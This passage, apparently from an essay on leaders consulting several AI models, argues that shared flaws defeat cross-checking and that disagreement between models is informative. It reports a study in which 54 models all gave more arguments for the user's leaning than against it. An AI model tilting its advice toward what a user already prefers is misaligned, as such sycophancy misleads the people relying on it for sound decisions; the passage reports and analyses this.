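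Consulting several models from different companies protects a leader only against errors the models don't share. Suppose three models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1 per cent of the time. If half of each model's errors come from a shared flaw, all three will be wrong together about 10 per cent of the time. Sycophancy seems to be one such flaw. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If the prompts reveal which plan the leader prefers, all three models may therefore support it because of sycophancy.

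Disagreement between models is more useful. If two give the landing about a 30 per cent chance of success and the third gives it 75 per cent, the leader can ask each what it assumed. He may find that the third, like Dulles in 1961, assumed reinforcements that he has no intention of sending.
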